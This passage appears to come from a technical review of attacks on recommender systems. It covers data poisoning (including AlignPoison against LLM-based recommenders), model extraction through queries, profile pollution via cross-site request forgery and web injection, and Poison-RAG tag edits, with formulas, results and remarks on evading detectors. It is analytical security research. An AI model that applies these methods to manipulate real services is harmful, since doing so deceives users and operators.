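For these reasons, newer attacks usually take their rewards from a surrogate, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did with LOKI, described earlier. Fan and colleagues extended CopyAttack by training a surrogate on the other service's data and adding the surrogate's reward to the real target's. This raised the hit rate from 26.0% to 29.2% on the smaller MovieLens dataset and from 27.0% to 28.4% on a larger one.

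Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, trained their agent entirely on a surrogate recommender, a simple matrix factorisation model. The agent selects real profiles from another film service and makes small edits to them. Training took 1.5 million steps in 15 simulated recommenders, each reset every 4,000 steps. Collecting that many rewards from a real system would take about 86 years at one every half hour.

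The resulting attack transferred well. With fake profiles equal to 3% of users, the target item reached the top ten for about 25% of NeuMF's users. A simple rule that linked the target to popular items achieved 9.5%. The evaluation did not compare the agent with another learned attack.

| Attack | State | Action | Reward | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonRec* | Fake history so far | Next item | Page views of the targets | Victim, after injection |
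| CopyAttack | Target and profiles injected so far | A real profile and the part to keep | Hit rate among 50 accounts | Victim, after every three profiles |
| LOKI | Item groups chosen so far | Next group | Estimated rise in the targets' scores | Surrogates |
| Agate and colleagues | Fake profiles so far, targets and intended audience | A real profile and a small edit | Change in the target's hit rate | Surrogate |

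A recommender that updates every half hour could supply CopyAttack's ten rewards in five hours. Ten rewards might be enough to choose between a few prepared plans, but they are far too few to train an agent like the one used by Agate and colleagues, so in practice most of the learning has to happen on a surrogate.

### Planning from the clean model alone

AlignPoison (Zhang et al., October 2026) attacks generative recommenders without needing a reward. The attacker queries the recommender before injecting anything, plans all the fake histories at once and waits for the operator to train on them. The attack doesn't depend on when the operator retrains, but the attacker can't correct a bad plan.

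Each fake history consists of one or two opening items, then a popular trigger item, then the target. In the tests, the targets came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and the triggers from the 20 most popular items. The attacker still has to decide which opening items to use and how often.

Ideally, the attacker would give each opening Q a number of fake histories n_Q that maximises

sum over Q of μ(Q) × A(Q, n_Q)

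without exceeding the injection budget. Here μ(Q) is the share of real histories that end with Q and then the trigger, and A(Q, n_Q) is the chance that the target appears in the list after such a history once the model has trained on the fake data. The attacker can observe neither, but μ(Q) is a product of two simpler quantities:

μ(Q) = share of histories in which Q comes just before the last item × probability that the trigger follows Q

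AlignPoison replaces each of them with a signal that the attacker can read from recommendation lists. To estimate how common an opening is, it submits each catalogue item as a one-item history and counts how often every item i appears in the returned lists. If that count is c(i), then

exposure(i) = (c(i) + ε) ÷ sum over all observed items j of (c(j) + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The exposure of a two-item opening is the geometric mean of its items' exposures. To estimate how naturally the trigger follows an opening, AlignPoison submits the opening and notes the trigger's rank in the list. It discards openings for which the trigger does not appear at all. The others receive a score:

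U(Q) = φ(rank of the trigger after Q)^a × exposure(Q)^b

φ is a function that falls as the rank gets worse, and a and b set the weight of each signal. Because the score is a product, a weakness in either signal lowers it.

AlignPoison divides the budget among the openings in proportion to exp(U(Q)/α). Giving it all to the highest-scoring opening would be risky, since the score is only an estimate. The example below uses invented scores and a budget of 100 fake histories.

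| Opening | Score U | Histories at α = 0.1 | Histories at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting oil, angle gauge | 0.9 | 99 | 64 |
| Steel ruler, angle gauge | 0.4 | 1 | 23 |
| Work gloves, steel ruler | 0.1 | 0 | 13 |

In tests on Amazon office products, α = 0.5 worked best. A value of 0.1 concentrated the budget too much, and values of 1 or more spread it too evenly.

### How much the queries add

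Zhang and colleagues measured lift, the increase in the target's hit rate on test histories that end with the trigger. The table gives this lift in percentage points for ten-item lists. "Best rival" is the strongest of four other ways of choosing the opening: random items, popular items, items that often occur with the target, and an adapted version of an earlier optimised attack. Like AlignPoison, all four place the trigger directly before the target.

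| Dataset | Fake share | Random items, no trigger | Random opening, trigger | Best rival | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
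| MicroLens short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

The trigger accounts for much of the effect, and it takes no queries because bestsellers are public. Using queries to choose the opening helped most with the smaller budget and on MicroLens, where it roughly doubled the lift. On office products at 1%, it added only 0.4 points over random openings. Random openings did slightly better there in shorter lists, by 0.1 points in the top three and 1.9 in the top five.

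Small differences in these results may be due to chance. The lift from popular openings on office products fell from 11.5 to 5.0 points when the budget doubled, though a larger budget should not weaken an attack. The training settings list only one random seed, so the results do not show how much the lift varies between training runs. The large gains on MicroLens and on industrial products at 0.5% are more convincing than the differences on office products at 1%.

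There were few fake histories compared with the real uses of the triggers. The most popular trigger among the industrial products occurred more than 2,300 times in the clean data. The attack could still succeed because the target only had to rank above the tenth item in the list, and real customers' next choices may be spread over hundreds of products. One customer had looked at cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and the trigger, a digital caliper. The attack moved the target, a metal hose clamp, from outside that customer's top 50 recommendations to first place.

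Neither signal helped much alone. On office products at 0.5%, the lift in the top three was 16.6 points with both signals, 11.2 with the trigger's rank only, 4.8 with exposure only, and 10.0 with random openings. Exposure alone may have done worse than random because the exposure score estimates only μ(Q), how often real users reach a context, and does not directly measure A(Q, n_Q), how strongly fake histories change the list in that context.

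The attack needed few queries. With a 0.5% injection budget on MicroLens, the lift in the top ten was:

| Queries | Lift in points |
|---|---|
| None, random openings | 11.3 |
| 20 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 21.0 |
| 100 | 22.5 |
| Full set of candidate openings | 23.2 |

Two-item openings produced a lift of 23.2 points, compared with 17.5 for single items, and a third item added only 0.4. The lift fell to 20.1 points when several targets shared one trigger. AlignPoison also worked on a recommender built on a different language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, where the lift was 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random openings.

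### Detection and access

An operator who monitored only average accuracy might not have noticed the attack. With a 0.5% fake share and no trigger in the history, the hit rate for users' actual next choices rose slightly on both product datasets. On MicroLens it fell from 6% to 4%. Zhang and colleagues call this drop minor, but it is a third of the original rate.

They also tried two detectors. Fraudulent Action Propagation, a method from 2015, starts with a few suspicious users and spreads suspicion to others through shared items. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, no better than flagging users at random. They chose the five starting users for their activity and the rarity of their items, without knowing which users were fake. An operator who had already identified some fake accounts could start from those and might do better.

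The other detector looked for unusual histories in the model's internal representations. It gave a random AlignPoison history a higher anomaly score than a random real one 64% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For fake histories with popular openings, the figure was 88% to 94%. AlignPoison's histories are therefore harder to detect than those, but they still differ from real ones. The test left the target off the end of each fake history, so it did not measure how unusual the complete history looked.

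Simpler checks might have caught the fake histories. All fake histories for a given target end with the same two items, and neither detector checks for a sudden increase in how often one such pair appears. Zhang and colleagues removed users with fewer than five interactions from the Amazon data, then added fake histories of at most four items. Applying the same filter afterwards would have removed every fake history. An attacker could avoid this filter with a three-item opening, which worked just as well on MicroLens.

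The largest assumption is that the attacker can submit any history to an API and receive a ranked list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on this access. Ordinary shops and video services base recommendations on an account's own recorded behaviour, so to submit a two-item history, an outsider would have to open a fresh account or clear an old one, click both items and read the resulting page. One person could make a hundred such queries by hand. Starting with every item in the catalogue is manageable for the 3,686 items in one of the product datasets, but not for a shop with millions.

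The responses would also be noisier than in the experiment. A live service may add advertisements, filter out some items or use the user's location, and any of these can change the trigger's rank. The attacker could replace some of the one-item queries with product pages that list what other customers viewed, which don't require an account, but the shop may produce those lists with a different model from the one the attacker wants to poison.

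## Copying a recommender through a limited number of queries

AlignPoison needs only a few dozen queries because it plans one kind of attack on a few items. An attacker who wants to compare thousands of plans needs far more answers, but can first copy the recommender and then get those answers from the copy, without further queries to the original.

Yue and colleagues introduced this kind of model extraction for recommenders in 2021. Their attacker has no real interaction data and does not know which items are popular, so the attacker has to make up the histories to submit. For each history, the victim model returns its 100 highest-ranked items in order, without scores.

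### Making up the histories

The simplest history is a series of random items. It is easy to produce, but few customers behave that way, so most of the recommender's answers concern situations that never arise. Yue and colleagues instead build the history from the recommender's own output. The attacker submits one random item, say a tent, picks an item from the returned list, perhaps a sleeping bag, and adds it to the history. The attacker then submits both items, picks again, and continues until the history is long enough. A sequential recommender learns to predict what people choose next, so a history built from its lists resembles a real one.

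Yue and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of 5,000 histories, each with 200 items for MovieLens 1M and 50 for two sparser datasets, Steam games and Amazon beauty products. The attacker collects a new recommendation list after every item, so the 5,000 histories produce a million lists on MovieLens and 250,000 on each of the other datasets. On MovieLens, the attacker makes about as many clicks as all the real users combined.

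### Learning from the order of a list

Without scores to imitate, the surrogate has to learn from the order of the items. Let s(i) be the surrogate's score for the item in place i of the victim's list, and let n(i) be its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. For a list of k items, the training loss is:

loss = (1/(k − 1)) × sum over i = 1 to k − 1 of max(0, s(i+1) − s(i) + λ₁)
 + (1/k) × sum over i = 1 to k of max(0, n(i) − s(i) + λ₂)

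The first sum penalises the surrogate when it does not score an item at least λ₁ higher than the next one in the victim's list. The second penalises it when it does not score a listed item at least λ₂ higher than the random item it is compared with.

Suppose the victim returns A, B and C, and the attacker draws D, E and F as rivals. The surrogate currently scores A at 2.0, B at 2.2, C at 0.9, D at 0.1, E at 1.0 and F at 0.5. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.0, the values that Yue and colleagues used for Steam, the penalties are:

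| Required order | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 2.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B above C | 0.9 − 2.2 + 0.5 = −0.8 | 0 |
| A above D | 0.1 − 2.0 + 1.0 = −0.9 | 0 |
| B above E | 1.0 − 2.2 + 1.0 = −0.2 | 0 |
| C above F | 0.5 − 0.9 + 1.0 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first sum contributes 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35 and the second 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.55. The next training step raises the scores of A and C and lowers those of B and F. C already scored higher than F, but not by enough.

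Many different sets of scores bring this loss to zero. The attacker cannot tell whether the victim scored A slightly or much higher than B, and learns nothing about the order of the items below the hundredth place.

### Recommending well without agreeing

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish the transfer of attacks from two other measures of a stolen model. Accuracy is how well it does the original task, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answers as the victim. For recommenders, the usual measure of accuracy is the hit rate for users' actual next choices, also called recall. The usual measure of fidelity is agreement:

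agreement@K = (items that appear in both models' top-K lists) ÷ K

If the victim and the copy share six of their top ten items, agreement@10 is 0.6, whatever the order of those six.

Yue and colleagues copied three types of model on three datasets. The models were SASRec, NARM (a recurrent network that reads a history one item at a time) and BERT4Rec (which learns by filling in items hidden at random in a history). On average, the copies kept about 94.5% of the original models' recall. Their average agreement@10 was only 0.574 with histories built from the victim's lists, and 0.452 with random histories.

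Recall and agreement can move in opposite directions. When Yue and colleagues copied NARM on the Steam data using random histories, the copy's recall was 0.849, compared with 0.848 for the victim, and agreement was 0.642. Histories built from the victim's lists raised agreement to 0.722 but lowered the copy's recall to 0.806.

Recall and agreement depend on different parts of the ranking. To measure recall, Yue and colleagues mixed each user's actual choice with 100 random items and checked whether the model ranked it in the top ten of these 101. In the beauty dataset, which has 54,542 items, an item ranked 3,000th overall would have only five or six of the random items ahead of it, so it would count as a success. Agreement compares only the top ten items in the full ranking. A copy can therefore have high recall by placing suitable items somewhere in the top tenth of the catalogue, even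 if most of the products it shows users differ from the victim's.

### Why sparse data makes copying harder

For NARM, agreement was 0.747 on MovieLens and only 0.425 on the beauty data. MovieLens has 3,416 films in these tests, so a million made-up interactions cover each film almost 300 times on average. On the beauty data, 250,000 interactions cover each product fewer than five times. The victim model is also trained on only between six and seven real interactions per product. Its ranking of obscure products may therefore depend on a handful of people, and the attacker has to reproduce that ranking from a few lists.

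Yue and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity by removing users and products with few interactions from the beauty data. As the minimum rose from five to eight interactions, agreement rose from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. For NARM, it rose from 0.559 to 0.726 at a minimum of seven, then fell to 0.690 at eight. The filter also shrinks the catalogue, which by itself makes agreement easier, so the test does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

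Additional queries helped a lot at first and then very little. An attacker who did not know the victim model's type did best by training a NARM copy, which reached an average agreement of 0.597 across the victims, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec.

### Real data in place of queries

Zhu, Fan and colleagues considered so many queries unrealistic and gave their attacker some real data instead (*Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, 2023). The attacker holds a tenth of the victim's training data and queries the victim only for the users in it, receiving 50 items for each. The attacker may also have auxiliary data on the same items from different users, such as a competitor's sales records.

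The attacker first trains a separate model on the auxiliary data, which gives a vector for every item. The copy learns its own item vectors from the victim's data. For each user and item, a small neural layer then decides how much weight to give each vector:

item vector used = α × copy's vector + (1 − α) × auxiliary vector

The copy multiplies this by the user's vector to get a score, as in ordinary matrix factorisation. After training the copy on the known interactions, the attacker refines it on the lists with a loss much like the one above.

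The table shows agreement for two types of matrix factorisation. BPR learns to rank chosen items above others, and LMF estimates the probability that a user will choose an item. Ta-feng is a dataset of grocery purchases.

| What the attacker uses | BPR, MovieLens | LMF, MovieLens | LMF, Ta-feng | LMF, Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the victim's data | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus lists | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
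| The same, plus auxiliary data | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from auxiliary data on MovieLens and from the recommendation lists on Ta-feng. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MovieLens users have so many recorded interactions that the lists contain little new information.

The auxiliary data was unusually similar to the victim's. Zhu and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, trained the victim on one half, and gave the attacker the other half plus a tenth of the victim's. The attacker therefore held 55% of the original dataset, all from the same service. A real competitor's customers and catalogue would differ more, but auxiliary data still helped when only some of its items matched the victim's.

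Zhu and colleagues also ran Yue and colleagues' method against SASRec on MovieLens. Its agreement was 0.06 with 20 times as many queries as their own attack used, 0.49 with 25 times as many, and 0.51 with 30 times as many. Their own attack reached 0.62. The jump from 0.06 to 0.49 with a quarter more queries suggests that training failed when there were fewer queries, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many queries the older method needs.

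Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, returned to made-up histories but used 1% to 10% of the real data to make them more lifelike. Real people sometimes choose a recommended item and sometimes look for something else, so Zhang and Liu trained one small model to determine which happens next and another to predict which recommended item the person picks. They used the real data only to guide the histories, not to train the copy.

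With 5,000 histories and 100-item lists, average agreement was 0.643, up from 0.570 with Yue and colleagues' method. The gain was largest on the beauty data, where agreement for NARM rose from 0.410 to 0.651. With only 1% of the real data, agreement was still 0.618. Zhang and Liu count only the made-up histories as queries, but the attacker also needs the victim's list at every step of the real histories to learn when people leave the list. For a tenth of MovieLens 1M, this adds about 100,000 lists.

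### A language model as the customer

*LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random choice from each list with a choice by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The attacker can read the items' titles but interacts with the recommender only by clicking. At each step, the language model receives the recommended titles in shuffled order, along with the first and last few items of the history, and picks the next item to click. After some steps, it writes a summary of the imaginary customer's tastes, which is included in later prompts to keep those tastes stable.

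An attacker who builds histories only from recommended items learns little about the items the victim almost never recommends, even if the attacker chooses better among the recommended ones. With Yue and colleagues' method, hardly any new items appeared in the lists after 50 rounds on the beauty data. Zhao, Jing and colleagues therefore added enough random histories to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. For a catalogue of N items, this takes about 2.3 × N random picks, or 126,000 for the beauty data. If each history had 50 items, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, about half of the 5,000 histories were random.

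These random histories contributed more than the language model did. The table shows agreement@10 averaged over three model types and three datasets (beauty products, video games and Steam).

| Histories | Average agreement@10 |
|---|---|
| Random only | 0.627 |
| Yue and colleagues' method | 0.565 |
| Language model only | 0.595 |
| Language model and random | 0.697 |

The language model alone improved on random choices from the lists by 0.03, and mixing in random histories added another 0.10. Adding random histories to Yue and colleagues' method, which uses no language model, might therefore work nearly as well, but Zhao, Jing and colleagues did not test this.

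For BERT4Rec on the beauty data, the full method reached an agreement of 0.674, but the copy's recall was only 0.263, compared with the victim's 0.494. This is the reverse of the earlier pattern. The victim's lists contain only the top 100 items, less than 0.2% of that catalogue, and a copy can learn to rank these fairly well while ordering the rest badly.

Running the language model was cheap. For NARM on the beauty data, it cost about $38 when the model chose one item from each list and $7.69 when it chose five. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters did almost as well as GPT-4o-mini.

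### Turning places into weights

The loss in the three-item example treats the step from first to second place like the step from 99th to 100th. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, added a term that gives higher places more weight. The item in place j receives a value that shrinks by a constant factor with each place, and the attacker turns these values into weights that add up to 1:

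value(j) = α^(j−1)
weight(j) = exp(value(j)/τ) ÷ sum over all places t of exp(value(t)/τ)

The new term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It compares these weights with probabilities computed from the copy's scores. The final loss is a weighted average of this term and the earlier loss.

Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and justify it by people's tendency to pay most attention to the top of a list. But the best value of α in their tests was 0.97, which with τ = 0.5 gives A, B and C weights of about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. In a list of 100, the first item would get only 1.6 times the weight of the tenth and 6.7 times that of the hundredth. This fairly even spread fits poorly with the explanation about attention. The attacker also has to assume the weights,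 because a ranked list does not show how much higher the victim model scored one item than another.

Average agreement was 0.627, compared with 0.574 for Yue and colleagues' method. Part of this gain may come from the comparison itself, because most of the older method's MovieLens and Steam figures match Yue and colleagues' published figures to three decimal places, even though the victim models in the two papers had different recall. One of the few exceptions is the agreement for BERT4Rec on Steam, which is 0.607 where Yue and colleagues reported 0.667. All the other figures for that copy are identical.

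### Recommenders with a hidden prompt

A recommender built on a language model may receive a user's history as text, preceded by a prompt that the operator keeps secret. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PUDA, a method for an attacker who has 20% of the interactions but has neither the prompt nor the model.

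The attacker doesn't have the operator's prompt, so GPT-4o is given examples of users' histories and next choices and writes several instructions that could connect them. The attacker scores each instruction by how well a surrogate using it predicts real users' choices. GPT-4o then combines the two best instructions and varies others, and these steps repeat until the best score stops improving. The resulting prompt works well but may not resemble the operator's, because the score never compares the surrogate's answers with the victim's.

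In the next stage, the attacker begins querying the victim. The attacker alters the known histories by swapping or deleting items, queries the victim once for each altered history, and trains the surrogate on both the real choices and the victim's answers. Agreement between the surrogate and the victim rose as the attacker's share of the data grew from 10% to 30%. It was much higher for lists of 50 or 100 items than for the top five, which users see first.

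The attacker knew more about the victim model in the experiment than in the threat model, because the surrogate came from the same family. The victim was the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and the surrogate was the 1-billion-parameter version.

### Comparing the studies

| Work | Query budget | List length | Real data | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 histories | 100 | None | Known, unknown in some tests |
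| Zhu and colleagues | One list for each known user | 50 | A tenth of the victim's, plus auxiliary data | Known, unknown in some tests |
| Zhang and Liu | 5,000 histories, plus lists for real ones | 100 | 1% to 10% | Known, unknown in some tests |
| LLM4MEA | 5,000 histories | 100 | None in the main setting | Known, unknown in some tests |
| Cognitive-distribution framework | Not stated | Not stated | None for the copy | Apparently known |
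| PUDA | One query for each altered history, total not stated | Next item | 20% | Unknown, but from the same family |

Four of the studies used the same beauty and Steam datasets and the same three types of model. The next table gives average agreement@10 on these two datasets, using each paper's own figures.

| Source of the figures | Random histories | Yue and colleagues' method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
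| Yue and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.53 | |
| Zhang and Liu | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Cognitive-distribution framework | | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Random histories scored higher in the LLM4MEA tests than the new methods did in two of the other papers. Most of the difference comes from the beauty data, where random histories gave an agreement of 0.04 for BERT4Rec in 2021 and 0.70 in 2025. How researchers train the victim and the copy evidently matters at least as much as how the attacker makes up histories, so these averages cannot be used to rank the methods across papers.

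Zhu and colleagues' figures are even harder to compare, because they measure agreement over the whole recommendation list. Oliynyk and colleagues found similar problems in the much larger literature on stealing image classifiers. Few of the 47 papers they reviewed explicitly stated a threat model, and some that stated one never tested it.

### When a query means acting out a session

All six studies trained their own victim models and let the attacker query them directly. On most websites, as with AlignPoison, an outsider would have to create each history by clicking on items. Histories built from recommended items suit this well because the attacker only clicks what the page shows, whereas random histories require searching for each item.

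The number of lists then becomes a serious obstacle. At five seconds per click, 250,000 clicks take two weeks in one uninterrupted session, and a million take 58 days. Using many accounts in parallel would be faster but easier to notice. On a video service that registers a view only after 30 seconds, 250,000 views would take almost three months. If the recommender learns only from purchases, 250,000 purchases at $10 each would cost $2.5 million, compared with $38 or less for the language model that chooses them.

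Long sessions on a live service also change the system that the attacker is trying to copy. An API could answer queries without recording them, but a website logs the attacker's clicks. If the operator trains on these logs, the extraction adds 5,000 fake users to the data, nearly as many as the real users in MovieLens 1M. If the service updates its parameters every half hour, the first and last lists of a two-week extraction come from quite different models.

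Customers rarely scroll through 100 recommendations, as Zhao, Jing and colleagues point out. They varied the list length from 10 to 200 for NARM on the beauty data and found that shorter lists produced worse copies. Zhang and Liu found a smaller effect, and their attack still worked with 50 items.

In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the attacker asks for the recommendations of real users whose histories are already known, but normally only an account's owner sees its recommendations. They suggest that the attacker might have stolen the accounts. Replaying a known history on a new account would not help immediately against matrix factorisation, which has no vector for a new user until the operator trains or separately computes one.

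### Whether agreement predicts transfer

A copy that agrees with the victim can still be a poor guide for an attack. An attacker usually wants to promote an item that hardly anyone sees, and agreement@10 covers only items already at the top. Two copies could both match the victim's top ten perfectly but lead to very different plans because one ranks the target 11th and the other ranks it 11,000th.

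Yue and colleagues compared profile pollution planned on NARM copies with the same attack planned on the victim. The attack planned on the copies achieved 94.8% of the effect on MovieLens, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on the beauty data. Agreement between copy and victim was 0.747, 0.722 and 0.425 respectively. The attack transferred much better on MovieLens than on Steam, even though agreement was almost the same. Data poisoning worked about equally well whether it was planned on the copy or on the victim. They suspect that their way of building fake profiles limited this attack more than the quality of the copy did.

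PUDA gives some evidence that agreement helps. Its prompt search produced higher agreement than two other ways of finding a prompt, and the resulting attacks had higher hit rates on all three datasets. But the effects were tiny. On the beauty data, the complete attack raised the targets' hit rate in the top 50 from 0.03% to 0.09%, or from about 13 to 37 of 40,226 users. The attack required around 800 fake accounts, as well as rewritten product titles.

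Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied why similar copies can behave differently. Many models fit a limited set of answers about equally well. In one test, they copied a chest X-ray classifier, and the copy gave the same label as the victim for about 96% of images. They then created groups of 5,000 variants of the copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. The variants still matched the victim about 96% of the time.

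Each variant disagreed with the copy on at most about 4% of images, but different variants disagreed on different images. About 30% of images were labeled differently by at least one variant when the changes were smallest, and more than 70% were when the changes were largest. These shares are high partly because there were 5,000 variants, so even a rare error is likely to appear in at least one of them. They therefore overstate the risk that any one copy is wrong about a given image.

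Baltz and colleagues tested classifiers rather than recommenders and did not measure how well attacks transfer. If recommenders behave similarly, a plan that works on one copy may exploit a quirk the victim lacks. An attacker could train several copies on the same recorded lists and discard plans that work on only one of them. This would take more computation but no further queries. Plans that work on all the copies could still fail against the victim, because every copy would lack the same information about items the victim rarely recommends.

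## Attacks that take effect without retraining

If a recommender trains every Sunday, fake users added on Tuesday have no effect for five days, and the operator can use that time to find and delete them. But many recommenders read a user's latest history each time they build a list, so a false click in a real person's history can change that person's next list within seconds.

Some recommenders use a model f that scores an item from both the user's history x and the item's content d, such as its title, description, tags or image. Poisoning changes f, which takes a training run, whereas pollution changes x and editing the item's page changes d, both without retraining. Neither of these quicker attacks works on plain matrix factorisation, because it scores items from the learned vectors p_u and q_i alone.

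A long retraining interval also makes attacks that don't depend on retraining easier to plan. While the model stays the same, a copy made on Monday is still accurate on Friday, and a seller who tries three descriptions can tell which one worked. On a service that deploys new parameters every half hour, poisoning takes effect nearly as fast as these attacks, and most of this advantage disappears.

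### Pollution and poisoning planned on the same copy

Yue and colleagues planned both kinds of attack on the models they had copied through queries, then tested them on the originals. To pollute a history, their attacker appends the target item and uses the copy's gradient to calculate how that item's vector should change to raise the target's score. No real item has exactly the resulting vector, so the attacker tries the ten nearest items on the copy and keeps the one that works best. The attacker repeats this until the history has ten extra films on MovieLens, or two extra items on the sparser datasets.

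The poisoning attack added fake users equal to 1% of the number of real users. Each fake history alternates between targets and items that the copy scores as poor matches for them, so that the retrained model learns to recommend the targets after almost any item.

The table shows NDCG@10, a ranking score. Yue and colleagues ranked each target against 100 random items. A target in the top ten scores 1 ÷ log₂(place + 1), so first place scores 1, and a target below tenth scores 0. "Popular" means the top fifth of items and "unpopular" the bottom fifth.

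| Dataset | Targets | Model | Before | After pollution | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Popular | SASRec | 0.217 | 0.981 | 0.351 |
| MovieLens 1M | Popular | NARM | 0.202 | 0.987 | 0.205 |
| MovieLens 1M | Unpopular | SASRec | 0.008 | 0.760 | 0.032 |
| Beauty products | Medium | NARM | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.217 |
| Beauty products | Unpopular | NARM | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.086 |
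| Beauty products | Unpopular | SASRec | 0.009 | 0.557 | 0.235 |

Pollution appeared far stronger than poisoning on MovieLens, where the two attackers had unequal access. The pollution attacker added films to every test user's history immediately before the recommender ranked the target. This requires write access to 6,040 real accounts, which Yue and colleagues assume the attacker gains through malware. The poisoning attacker used 60 fake accounts and did not change the test users' histories.

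If the attacker could pollute only 60 typical users, SASRec's average score for popular targets would rise from 0.217 to 0.225. Poisoning with 60 fake users raised it to 0.351. To match that, the attacker would have to pollute about 1,060 users. For NARM, which poisoning barely affected, polluting 23 users would be enough.

Pollution also promoted one item at a time, whereas the fake users promoted 25 together. If the fake users' profiles were as long as the histories invented for the copying stage, each target received about 240 fake interactions on MovieLens and 400 on the beauty data. An average film had almost 300 real interactions and an average beauty product fewer than seven, which may be why poisoning did so much better on beauty products. The same fake users could have given a single target 25 times as many interactions.

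Yue and colleagues did not test how long pollution lasts. As the user watches or buys other things, the false items move back in the history and eventually drop out of the fixed number of recent items that the model reads. If they are still there at the next training run, they also become poisoned training data.

### False activity from real browsers

Xing and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could add false entries to people's histories without malware or passwords. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a prepared web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another service, such as YouTube. The service accepts the request as the visitor's own action because the visitor is logged in there. The forged requests reported to YouTube that the visitor had started a video and watched it for a long time.

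Xing and colleagues didn't need a copy of YouTube's recommender to attack it. They watched candidate videos from a fresh account and checked its recommendations to find out which ones would lead YouTube to recommend the targets. They then promoted videos from 100 well-known channels to new accounts. The attack worked for every channel, and the targets took both of the personalised places beside each of 114 test videos. They also promoted a new video of their own, after volunteers had watched it together with another of their videos fewer than 70 times.

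The attack was less effective on real users. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a target beside all three videos they chose to watch. Longer histories seemed to offer some protection, although a target appeared in nearly 80% of further tests on one account with almost 3,500 earlier viewings.

On Amazon, the attack put about 78% of 3,200 bestselling products on the home page of a new account. The attack succeeded less often with less popular products, because Amazon had recorded few links between them and other products. Amazon built one of its lists from the customer's latest search alone, so the next real search would presumably have undone that part of the attack.

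Xing and colleagues measured how long an attack's effect lasted on Google's personalised search, which is not a recommender but also used people's histories. The effect of a few recent searches ended after ten minutes or four further queries, whichever came first. When pages were promoted with a larger set of false searches, 72 of 100 kept their higher position after 60 unrelated searches. But this longer-lasting attack succeeded in only 17% of attempts on first-page results, compared with 44% for the short-lived one.

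The attack depended on services accepting requests from other websites, and Xing and colleagues noted that each service could stop it with fairly simple steps. In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who controls a wireless hotspot, router or proxy server and so does not need a website. The attacker inserts a script into unencrypted web pages as they pass through, and the script makes the visitor's browser open chosen videos or products in the background. YouTube's encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker changes a different page.

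They tested profile pollution with a private router and nine YouTube accounts of their own. They chose 100 target videos that YouTube already recommended alongside particular other videos, then added those other videos to the accounts' histories. Many more targets appeared on the home pages of the five accounts with cleared histories than on those of the four with intact histories. This agrees with what Xing and colleagues saw, though nine accounts is a small sample. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the same approach promoted none of 50 targets. The home page section they attacked seemed to contain products that Taobao itself wanted to promote, so a user's history had little influence there.

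This type of attack requires access to a network that many people use, and it works only on those who load an unencrypted page. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also used a form of data poisoning, in which false visits link pairs of items for all users.

### Changing the tags that a recommender reads

Operators use item text in recommenders partly to handle new products. A model that identifies items only by number can't place a new one until it has trained on some interactions with it, but a text encoder can turn the item's description into a vector immediately. For the same reason, rewriting an existing item's description can change its position without retraining.

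*Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) attacks a recommender that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The recommender averages the text vectors of the films a user has rated, retrieves the films closest to that average, and has a language model reorder them. None of these steps involves training on users' behaviour, so a change to a film's text takes effect as soon as the system encodes that text again.

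Their attacker sees the recommendations but not the model and can change only tags, up to five per film. The aim is to make popular films less visible and unpopular ones more visible. A tag t suits film i if it is typical of the opposite popularity class and still fits the film:

score(t, i) = log(P(t | target class) ÷ P(t | film's own class)) × similarity(t, i)

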